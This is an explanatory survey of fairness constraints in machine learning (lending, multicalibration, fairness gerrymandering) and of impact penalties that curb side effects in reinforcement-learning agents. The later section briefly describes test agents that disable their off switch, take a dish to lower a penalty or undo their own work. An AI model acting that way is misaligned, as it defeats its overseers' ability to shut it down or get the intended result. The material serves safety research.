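A group's rate depends on all its members, including people so far above or below the threshold that the decision about them is clear. So two groups can have different rates even when the clinic applies the same sensible rule to every patient. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

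The example favours critics of fairness constraints because a blood test can check the label, tests are not scarce, and everyone roughly agrees on when screening is worthwhile. The thresholds also show who loses, but not how much. Screening has no net benefit at a risk of 1.5 per cent, so a patient at 2 per cent who goes unscreened loses only a modest expected benefit.

### Loans that hurt the borrower

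A constraint can also cause harm that appears only later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to people from two groups. A borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults, so a loan she probably can't repay is bad for both her and the bank.

For example, suppose the bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80 per cent. Suppose also that repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and default takes away 100. The borrower breaks even at 67 per cent. If her chance of repayment is between 67 and 80 per cent, a loan on average raises her score but loses the bank money.

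Suppose the disadvantaged group, A, has 100 members. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Share of group A with a loan | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% | +7 |
| 50% | +10.75 |
| 80% | +3.25 |
| 100% | −1.75 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank lends to 20 per cent of the group. A little more lending would help the group, but beyond 50 per cent each further loan lowers the group's average score. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They distinguish relative harm, when a group does worse than it would have with an unconstrained bank, from active harm, when its average score falls.

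If the bank must now satisfy demographic parity and wants to lend to 80 per cent of a much larger group B, it raises A's rate to nearly 80 per cent, because refusing good customers in B would cost it more than making bad loans in A. Group A's average score then rises by about 3 points instead of 7, which is relative harm. If B's rate were 95 per cent, A's average score would fall. The danger is greatest when A is small, because the bank then has the least reason to compromise on B's rate.

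Equal opportunity can cause the same overlending, but it can also make the bank lend less to group A than it would without the constraint. Lending falls if the bank already accepts a larger share of A's repayers than of B's, even though it accepts fewer of A's members overall. Liu and colleagues found cases where parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the reverse is true.

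They also prove that an unconstrained bank never causes active harm, assuming a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to benefit the bank than to benefit the borrower. A lender that profits from fees on ruinous loans would violate that assumption. The model covers a single round of lending and treats rejection as harmless on average, though it can be extended to count rejection as harmful. If the bank underestimates group A's scores, it lends that group too little, so a fairness constraint is more likely to help. The health care algorithm had this kind of measurement error.

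Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, looked for the opposite case, in which a fairer policy is also better for the bank. Lending to someone just below the bank's break-even point costs the bank little on the first loan. If she repays, her score rises and the next loan to her is profitable. They prove that this later profit can outweigh the initial cost when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate, and the bank counts only the results of loans it makes. In tests based on American credit scores, for each policy that gave fairness only a small weight, some fairer policy did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one.

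In their model, a bank that measures its success by accuracy can appear more successful after a default, because a borrower whose score has collapsed is easier to predict. A fairness measure based on false negatives has a similar flaw. If rejection lowers people's scores by more than a default would, some of the people the bank rejects stop being creditworthy. They no longer count as wrongly rejected, so the measure improves.

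### Relaxing a constraint, or choosing one

One reply to the impossibility results is that nobody needs exact equality. Chouldechova points out that allowing a small difference in predictive value makes a wide range of error rates possible. If COMPAS had had its overall error rates, 32 per cent false positives and 37 per cent false negatives, in both racial groups, its predictive value would have been about 67 per cent for Black defendants and 56 per cent for White defendants. Some people would accept that 11-point gap in exchange for equal error rates.

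With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, the gap between the groups' predictive values is much larger. If both groups have a false positive rate of 15 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent, the predictive values are 82 and 54 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Approximation therefore works well mainly for groups that are already similar.

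Another reply is to pick the constraint that suits the decision. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to anyone with a high score. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is

(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a high score adds 12 months to a sentence, ProPublica's rates imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. There is a strong case for judging this use by the false positive rate. Where a high score brings help instead, as with a federal tool meant to guide support for people on supervision, the people the tool misses lose out. Demographic parity may suit hiring or university admissions, where the law sometimes requires it, but Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predictions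 of reoffending.

This approach gives up on a definition of fairness that holds everywhere, and people whom a different definition would have favoured can still object. It is also awkward when one score is used for several decisions. Broward County used COMPAS scores at parole and probation as well as before trial, and a constraint chosen for one stage may be wrong for another.

### Changing the decision

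An unequal error rate matters less when the error itself does less damage. Many Americans miss court dates because they have no transport, and a judge then usually issues a warrant for their arrest. A court could use predictions of who will fail to appear to offer free rides instead of to detain people, so that wrongly predicting someone will miss court would waste a fare rather than put that person in jail.

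Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated such a scheme for an invented city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents due in court. The budget was $10,000, rides cost $5 a mile, and Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30 per cent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710 extra appearances.

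The new decision lowers the stakes but doesn't remove the conflict, since the court still has to choose between more appearances and a more equal share of rides. Such an alternative also isn't always available, since a bank, for example, can't replace lending with something that costs a few dollars a mile.

### Weighing the consequences

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that no point between those two policies is the single correct one, because the choice depends on how much an equal share of rides is worth compared with 20 more people getting to court. A policymaker who weighs consequences directly has to make that judgment openly, while one who imposes a constraint makes it without having to say how many court appearances they would give up for equal shares.

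Liu and colleagues propose that, instead of meeting a fairness constraint, the bank raise group A's average score as far as possible while losing no more than a set amount of profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 50 per cent of the group if it could afford to lose 7.5 units on the additional 30 borrowers, and to fewer if it couldn't. This avoids the bad loans that parity would have required. But the rule doesn't take group B into account, so it permits any gap between the groups, and someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself will object.

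The bank also needs to know how loans affect credit scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that doesn't need a formula for this relationship, as long as designers can measure the later effect. They still have to wait for that effect to occur. An auditor can compare acceptance rates on the day the bank makes its decisions, but can't know how the loans affected borrowers until they have repaid or defaulted.

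## Can every constraint be listed in advance?

An employer that has settled on one definition of fairness still has to decide which groups it protects. Suppose its application form records ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, disability and whether the applicant was born abroad. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of answers. People also care about broader groups, such as disabled women wherever they were born. A group can include applicants who answered yes, those who answered no, or both for each attribute, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, including the whole population. With twenty attributes there are about 3.5 billion.

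A computer could write a constraint for each of 59,049 groups, but designers often use a much shorter list, with one entry per protected attribute. A model can satisfy every entry on that list and still treat some people very badly.

### Fair by race and fair by sex

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a rule that accepts all the Black men, all the White women and nobody else.

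| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule rejects every Black woman and every White man, yet an auditor who compares men with women, or Black with White applicants, finds no gap. If half the people in each combination of race and sex would do well, the rule also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for sex taken separately. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts that look fair but favour one party.

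Less extreme versions occur with ordinary methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for each attribute alone but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

Comparing people within smaller groups can also make an apparent bias disappear. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) gives the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women in autumn 1973. In most of the departments the paper shows, however, women had the higher acceptance rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A list of constraints therefore has to specify both which people to compare and at what level, such as across the university or within each department.

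Protecting every conceivable group is impossible. Rule F makes 80 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and those 80 people form a group with an error rate of 100 per cent. As Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone can accuse an imperfect model of unfairness to the people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups that someone could describe from the protected attributes, and they limit the product

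(group's share of the population) × (difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

For Black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With γ at 0.005, the rate for half the population could differ from the overall rate by up to one percentage point, but the rate for a group making up 1 per cent of the population could differ by up to 50 points. The limit has to allow for group size because a rate measured on a few people is unreliable. But it protects small groups least, and they also have the least influence on average loss.

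An auditor can train a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the protected attributes, instead of testing the groups one at a time. In the example, race and sex together predict every decision, which exposes the problem. But Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that no efficient method can find such a violation in every case when there are many attributes and a group can be defined by any number of them. Even so, standard learning software often works on real data.

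Kearns and colleagues built this search into training. One program, the Auditor, looks for the group with the worst violation. Another, the Learner, adds a penalty for that group and retrains. The researchers tested a version on data from 1,994 American communities, predicting which 30 per cent had the most violent crime. The Auditor compared false positive rates across groups of communities, which it could define by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, most of them about race. The resulting models ranged from about 12 per cent error with a violation of 0.025 to about 21 per cent error with no violation that the Auditor could find using an approximate search. A model that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The researchers measured both error and violation on the training data.

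### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) apply a similar idea to scores in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor can be calibrated for a large group and still ignore differences within it. Suppose half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half certainly won't. A score of 0.5 for everyone in the group is perfectly calibrated, but it harms the people who would repay. If the bank can use its data to tell the two halves apart, it has no good reason to give them the same score.

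Let pᵢ be the true probability that person i succeeds, given everything in the data, and let α be a small tolerance. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group S if, after setting aside at most a share α of S, it satisfies the following for every score v:

the average of pᵢ over people in S with score v is within α of v

The predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups C if this holds for every group in C. The groups can overlap and need not involve protected attributes.

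The algorithm for producing such a predictor corrects scores wherever it finds them wrong:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow bins.
2. For one group and one bin, collect the group's members whose scores lie in that bin. Skip them if there are too few.
3. Compare their average score with the share who succeeded in the data. If the difference is too large, add it to the score of each of these people.
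4. Continue through all the groups and bins until a full pass changes nothing.
5. Give everyone in the same bin that bin's average score.

In a version of the race and sex example with 100 people in each cell, 70 of the Black men and 70 of the White women would succeed, but only 30 of the Black women and 30 of the White men would. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated for men, women, Black people and White people. If C also includes the combinations, the algorithm raises the score for Black men from 0.5 to 0.7, because 70 per cent of them succeed. Three more corrections give the other cells their correct scores, and the algorithm stops.

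With overlapping groups, a correction for one can spoil the calibration of another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does uses the total squared distance between scores and true probabilities. In the example this starts at 400 × 0.2² = 16, and each correction removes 100 × 0.2² = 4, so there is room for only four corrections. In general, every correction removes at least some minimum amount, and the total can't fall below zero. The number of corrections is at most a constant times

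1/(α³λγ)

where λ is the width of a bin and γ is now the smallest group's share of the population. The number of groups doesn't appear in this limit.

The number of groups affects the amount of data required only through its logarithm. Going from ten attributes to twenty multiplies the number of groups by 59,049 but at most doubles the number of examples in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound. Protecting smaller groups, or protecting them more precisely, requires more data. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

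The basic algorithm still checks every group, which is practical for 59,049 groups but not for several billion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues replace this search with a learning program that looks for any pattern in the scores' errors. The algorithm then corrects the scores for any pattern the program finds, even one that doesn't match any single group in C. If the program always finds a pattern when a group in C has one, then finding none means that the scores are calibrated for every group in C, including those that nobody thought to examine. The proof depends on that condition, but finding such patterns is as hard in the worst case as the audit that Kearns and colleagues studied.

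This is the best available answer to the counting problem, and it reduces accuracy little, if at all. A designer can turn any existing predictor into a multicalibrated one while raising its average squared error by less than 6α, and if the corrections change the scores a lot, the new scores are more accurate. But multicalibration doesn't equalise error rates, and accurate scores can rarely do so when base rates differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this using the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that a genetic test should predict accurately within both populations, even if that means more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews.

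They also warn against demanding equal rates in every subgroup. Suppose the strongest students in one population apply to study engineering and the strongest in another apply to study business. Equal acceptance rates within each subject would then be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations.

### What the designer still has to choose

Multicalibration replaces a list of groups with a description of a class of groups, and someone has to write that description. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest, for example, groups defined by up to four attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, this covers 4,521 of the 59,049 possible groups, and an error that appears only in combinations of five could be missed. Recent work still starts from such a choice, and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which estimates multicalibration from incomplete labels, uses a finite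 collection of chosen subgroups in its main experiments.

The class can contain only groups that the recorded features can describe. If an employer doesn't record whether applicants care for a sick relative, it can't require accurate scores for carers. In the extreme case, where group membership is the only feature, everyone in a group must get the same score, so the model can't distinguish the capable members from the rest. Buyl and De Bie add that many protected characteristics are hard to record in fixed categories. Disabilities differ greatly from one another, for example, and people may report their ethnicity differently depending on the time and place. The count of 59,049 was based on the assumption that ten yes-or-no questions could capture such differences.

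The designer also has to choose which outcome to predict. Even if the health care algorithm described earlier had been multicalibrated for cost over a very large class of groups, it would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method addresses bias introduced while learning from data, and that unfair data are outside its scope.

Using the finished predictor also poses a practical difficulty. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode doesn't include a way to score people who weren't in the data. To score them, the designer has to save the corrections as a list of rules and apply them in order to each new person.

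### Why specifications have gaps

Groups are only one part of a fairness requirement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare writing an objective to writing a contract, and match the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons objectives do. Several of these reasons apply directly to fairness.

People who list fairness constraints, like people who draft contracts, don't foresee everything. An employer that screens applicants with timed games might limit the gaps between sexes and between races without thinking about applicants who can use only one hand. Buyl and De Bie report that companies with good processes for tackling bias can apply them only to biases they have anticipated. They quote one technology worker on how companies discover the others: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

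Drafting constraints also costs money. Even for a problem everyone has foreseen, somebody has to choose the measure, set the limit and collect the data, and much of this work doesn't carry over to the next system. Buyl and De Bie write that practitioners who tried general fairness toolkits found them hard to adapt to their own models.

A long list of fairness limits is also harder to enforce. Contract drafters have the same problem and leave out some terms because a more complicated contract leads to more disputes and more mistakes by courts. If a model treats all 59,049 groups alike and an auditor tests each one at the usual 5 per cent level, about 2,950 will look unfair by chance. The auditor can correct for this, as Bommasani and colleagues did with their hiring data, but the correction makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect.

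A fairness requirement can be clear in words and still be impossible to put into the objective, because nobody can check the facts it depends on. Some contract terms are useless for the same reason. An employer can't limit the difference in error rates between gay and straight applicants unless it knows who is gay, and applicants may have good reasons not to say. It also can't count the good applicants it rejected, since it never saw them work.

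Parties to a contract sometimes leave a term out deliberately because they expect to know more later. An employer could start with a limit on the difference in selection rates between groups and add one on error rates a year later, when it has data on job performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present this as a choice between releasing a system now and waiting for better information. Releasing it now may suit the employer, but it harms the applicants who are wrongly rejected while the employer gathers data in the first year, and they are unlikely to benefit from the revision. Some revision is necessary in any case, because the mix of applicants can change after release. Buyl and De Bie therefore want designers to keep measuring fairness while a system is in use.

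### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to it. Equal rates of treatment may indicate that a hospital treats two groups fairly, but a hospital that forces the rates to be equal can still treat the groups unfairly.

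Their main example is a test for a deadly disease whose preventive treatment has severe side effects. One group more often has the disease without symptoms, so the test misses more of its cases. For illustration, suppose each group has 100 people, ten of whom are ill. The test finds nine of the ten in one group and five of the ten in the other, with no false positives. Demographic parity then requires the hospital to treat four more people in the second group. But the hospital has no evidence about which four to choose, and only five of the remaining 95 are ill. On average, one in 19 of the extra treatments would go to someone who needed it, and the rest would harm healthy people.

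The same constraint can work well when the inequality has a different cause. If managers rate every member of one group half a point too low, an employer can correct the error by lowering that group's threshold by half a point. Weerts and colleagues accept that separate thresholds are justified in such a case, since a single threshold would hold the underrated group to a higher standard. Whether the constraint helps depends on how the inequality arose, and an employer can't tell that from the acceptance rates.

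Weerts and colleagues use invented cases, and most of their objections concern Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting thresholds after training. A designer who responds to a gap by finding a better test avoids the harm in the disease example. Checking the result against a measure that training never used also helps, as the blood tests did in the diabetes survey. But these remedies make the specification longer, because the designer now has to write down how large the gap may be, which ways of closing it are acceptable, and how to tell whether people are better off.

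### Bias outside the system

A constraint on a model limits only the model's output, and in most high-risk settings a person makes the final decision. Buyl and De Bie cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged defendants after seeing an algorithm's risk assessment. On average, they rated Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did, and White defendants as less risky. Scores that satisfied every listed constraint could therefore still lead to unequal decisions.

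An employer can respond by measuring who gets the job as well as whom the model recommends. Buyl and De Bie favour measuring the whole process in this way. Doing so takes in more of the system, but the measurements will still leave out some factors, such as who heard about the vacancy or who had the chance to acquire the skills.

Buyl and De Bie still consider fairness constraints a valuable part of broader solutions. They observe that many of the limitations belong to fairness itself, whoever makes the decision. A hiring manager who uses no algorithm also has blind spots, and her employer may find them harder to measure than a model's. Buyl and De Bie's argument counts against a company that claims to have removed all bias from its model, but much less against one that publishes the gaps it measured and admits that there may be others.

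### Omissions that are no accident

Contracts can also have gaps because one side wants them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a party who keeps quiet about a possible problem because raising it would reveal something to her disadvantage. They think this applies less obviously to a designer and a machine, which don't bargain with each other. It does fit an employer and the public, since an employer that suspects its model disadvantages women may prefer not to measure the disparity in case the results help someone sue.

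Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, criticize AI safety and fairness researchers for usually treating harmful objectives as accidents or poor design, and so assuming that companies would fix their systems if they had the right tools. If a harmful objective is profitable, the company may have chosen it knowingly, and a better way of writing constraints won't make the company use them.

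Fairness constraints can even make such an objective look respectable. Overdorf and colleagues imagine a fairness guarantee for Uber, the ride-hailing company, under which drivers from every protected group earn similar wages. They say that Uber matches drivers with passengers to maximise profit and minimise wages. The guarantee would then spread low wages evenly. A limit on the pay gap between groups can't detect this problem because wages are low in every group. A minimum wage would address it, but a company that wants to keep wages low has no reason to add one.

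Overdorf and colleagues agree that better design methods are "absolutely necessary" and argue only that they aren't enough. A written constraint can also be useful against an unwilling company, since a regulator can impose it and check the results. The criticism does affect the choice of remedy. A designer who overlooked a group needs a better search, such as multicalibration, but a company that left the group out deliberately needs a reason to change. Overdorf and colleagues suggest that regulation or taxes could provide one.

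Where neither is available, they propose tools that let people affected by a system resist it from outside. In one of their examples, residents reported false road closures to the navigation app Waze after it sent heavy traffic down their streets. Many of those residents may never have used the app, so a constraint that compared groups of its users would have left them out. The tactic also harms others if the traffic moves to the next street, where people may not know how to complain.

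## How do general safeguards against side effects work?

The need for a general safeguard is clearer for a robot than for a hiring model, because a robot's surroundings contain more breakable things than anyone will list. Leike and colleagues wanted a general heuristic because they doubted that a list of safety constraints would scale or carry over to new settings.

Most proposals subtract an impact penalty from the reward:

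reward − weight × (difference between the current state and a baseline state)

The designer has to choose how to measure the difference, which baseline to use and how heavily to weight the penalty. A bad choice can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Holding the omitted attributes still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the simplest theoretical case for such a safeguard. In their model, optimising an incomplete proxy does harm because the robot takes resources away from the omitted attributes. Suppose the robot must instead leave every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the designer uses this proxy:

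proxy = U(attributes the robot may change, omitted attributes at their starting values)

They prove in Proposition 2 that the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can visit, because the omitted attributes are at the values assumed in the proxy. Any gain on the proxy is a gain in true utility, however hard the robot optimises. The designer still has to weigh the included attributes correctly against one another, so the safeguard does not solve the problem of wrong weights that Cross and colleagues raised.

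In the four attributes example, the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7). Holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resources, which leaves only enough to keep revenue and engagement at 1, so utility stays at 16. The safeguard prevents the fall to 14.1, but also the rise to 20 that would come before it. It would do better if some resources were idle at the start. From (1, 1, 5, 5), for example, the system could raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without lowering the other two, and utility would go from 12 to 20.

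Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer can reach the best possible state by combining this safeguard with regular changes to the proxy. In each round, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds the rest constant. The recommender could first trade diversity for revenue, moving to (5, 1, 5, 7) with a utility of 18, and then trade well-being for engagement, moving to (5, 5, 5, 5) with a utility of 20. But this procedure needs measurements of diversity and well-being, which the designers left out of the proxy because they are hard to measure.

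Holding everything else constant is also hard in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown, so nobody can instruct a robot to leave them alone. Impact penalties are meant to have a similar effect, using a measure that doesn't depend on a list of attributes.

### Counting lost options

A crude penalty could count how many features of the world have changed. The penalty would be the same for moving a box across the room as for wedging it permanently into a corner, and its results would depend on which features the designer chose to count. Researchers have therefore concentrated on whether a change can be undone.

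A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because some tasks require them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty instead of a ban, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the small reward for taking a short cut across a room doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase the robot could have avoided.

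The most direct safeguard penalizes the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. After one irreversible action, even one as minor as cracking an egg, the penalty no longer discourages more serious damage, such as a kitchen fire.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, considers every state that the agent might want to reach later. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, where 1 means immediately and 0 means never. The penalty is

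average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, and the robot can break vases but not mend them. Ignoring the robot's position, there are eight possible states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact. If the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter, the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking two vases gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. Each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, even though the owner may value all three equally.

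Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing:

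penalty = |Q₁(a) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(nothing)|

The agent then maximises

reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ is the weight. The scale is usually Q₁(nothing) + … + Qₙ(nothing), which stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

For example, suppose the direct route across the room earns 1.00 and breaks the vase, while the detour earns 0.95. There is one auxiliary goal, such as putting flowers in the vase, and the scale is 1. Breaking the vase cuts the value of that goal by 0.9, and the detour leaves it unchanged. The direct route is then worth 1.00 − 0.9λ, so the robot prefers the detour when

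1.00 − 0.9λ < 0.95, or λ > 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.056

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, so nobody had to list the things to protect, such as flowers. In one grid, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. They think this works because the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, wrecking a machine interferes with many possible uses of a factory, so it probably interferes with the owner's intended use, even if nobody has described that use to the robot.

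Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while attainable utility preservation penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, including an increase. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost every goal for longer, and a penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder improvements that people want.

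### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the starting state. It works when only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it gives the agent an incentive to prevent other changes. Researchers call this interference. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first.

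The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds no penalty. But this baseline can encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase keeps counting as a difference from the baseline. The robot can collect its reward, then remove that difference by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Leike and colleagues had already warned of this in 2017, noting that inaction is a poor standard when its outcome is bad.

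Turner and colleagues used a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing on the latest step would not have saved it. The remedy is to simulate two futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both, and compare them.

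Even that simulation can fail. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

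Krakovna and colleagues, who had favoured the stepwise baseline in 2019, therefore recommended going back to inaction from the start. Neither baseline is right in every case. Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo an effect. Inaction from the start can encourage both actions, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. People want the agent to close the door but leave the rescued vase alone, because the rescue was the task. To tell the cases apart, the agent would have to know which effects people wanted.

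Both kinds of inaction also require a sensible definition of "doing nothing". A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash and spill any coffee over the seats, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage the car from spilling the coffee while driving. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for a car, but a designer would have to find a different default for each kind of task.

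### Tests on small grids

The first experiments used worlds of a few dozen states. Leike and colleagues had designed one of them, in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can retrieve it. The visible reward does not depend on the box's position, but the hidden performance score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

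In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues combined three measures of difference with the three baselines. They rescaled performance so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the undesired 0. On the box task, an agent without a penalty scored 0, and so did one penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both scored close to 1 with every baseline.

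The sushi and vase-rescue tasks tested whether the penalty itself made the agent behave badly. Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task. With the starting state as the baseline, both of the more refined penalties scored 0 on the sushi task because the agent took the dish. With inaction from the start as the baseline, relative reachability scored 0 on the vase task unless it ignored how long states take to reach. The stepwise baseline did well on all three tasks.

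These scores are close to a best case because the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the highest hidden performance score. A designer working outside a test world would not have that score.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five grids. The agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 hidden points for a side effect. The attainable utility agents used 30 random auxiliary goals and, by default, a weight of 0.67. "Pass" in the table means the best available outcome.

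| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off switch | Returning rescued vase | Stopping a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
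| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, any change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failures match the incentives described above. They don't show that counting goals is better than counting states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized any change.

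The agent in the last row also used a perfect model of its grid to simulate the future. A version that learned only from experience failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seemed to change the value of staying on by only 1 point, when the true difference from being shut down was 250.

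### Larger worlds

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states. A room with 20 objects, each in one of two conditions, has about a million states and about a trillion pairs. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried an approximation in which a neural network estimated how well the agent could still complete randomly chosen future tasks. In a puzzle with two boxes that the agent could push into irreversible positions, the approximation reduced side effects from 2 per episode to 0.53, while the exact method eliminated them. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximation reduced side effects from 3 to about 1.

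*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test suite. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A single disturbance can spread through a pattern for many steps, and the levels have billions of possible states. The agent earns rewards for building or removing cells of certain colours. Patterns of green cells don't affect its reward, and the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

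Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They trained a network to compress the screen into a single number and used that number as the reward for their one auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps to supply images for this network, then spent a million steps learning to pursue the auxiliary goal. Finally, it trained on the real task with the side-effect penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have evolved undisturbed.

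| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agent without a penalty used the same learning algorithm for the same total number of steps. It's surprising that a penalty could raise the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction, but they did not establish this.

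They also tried a much simpler penalty on any cell that differed from its starting state. In two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, it prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, though it earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. A starting-state penalty can therefore be a reasonable choice for a static environment.

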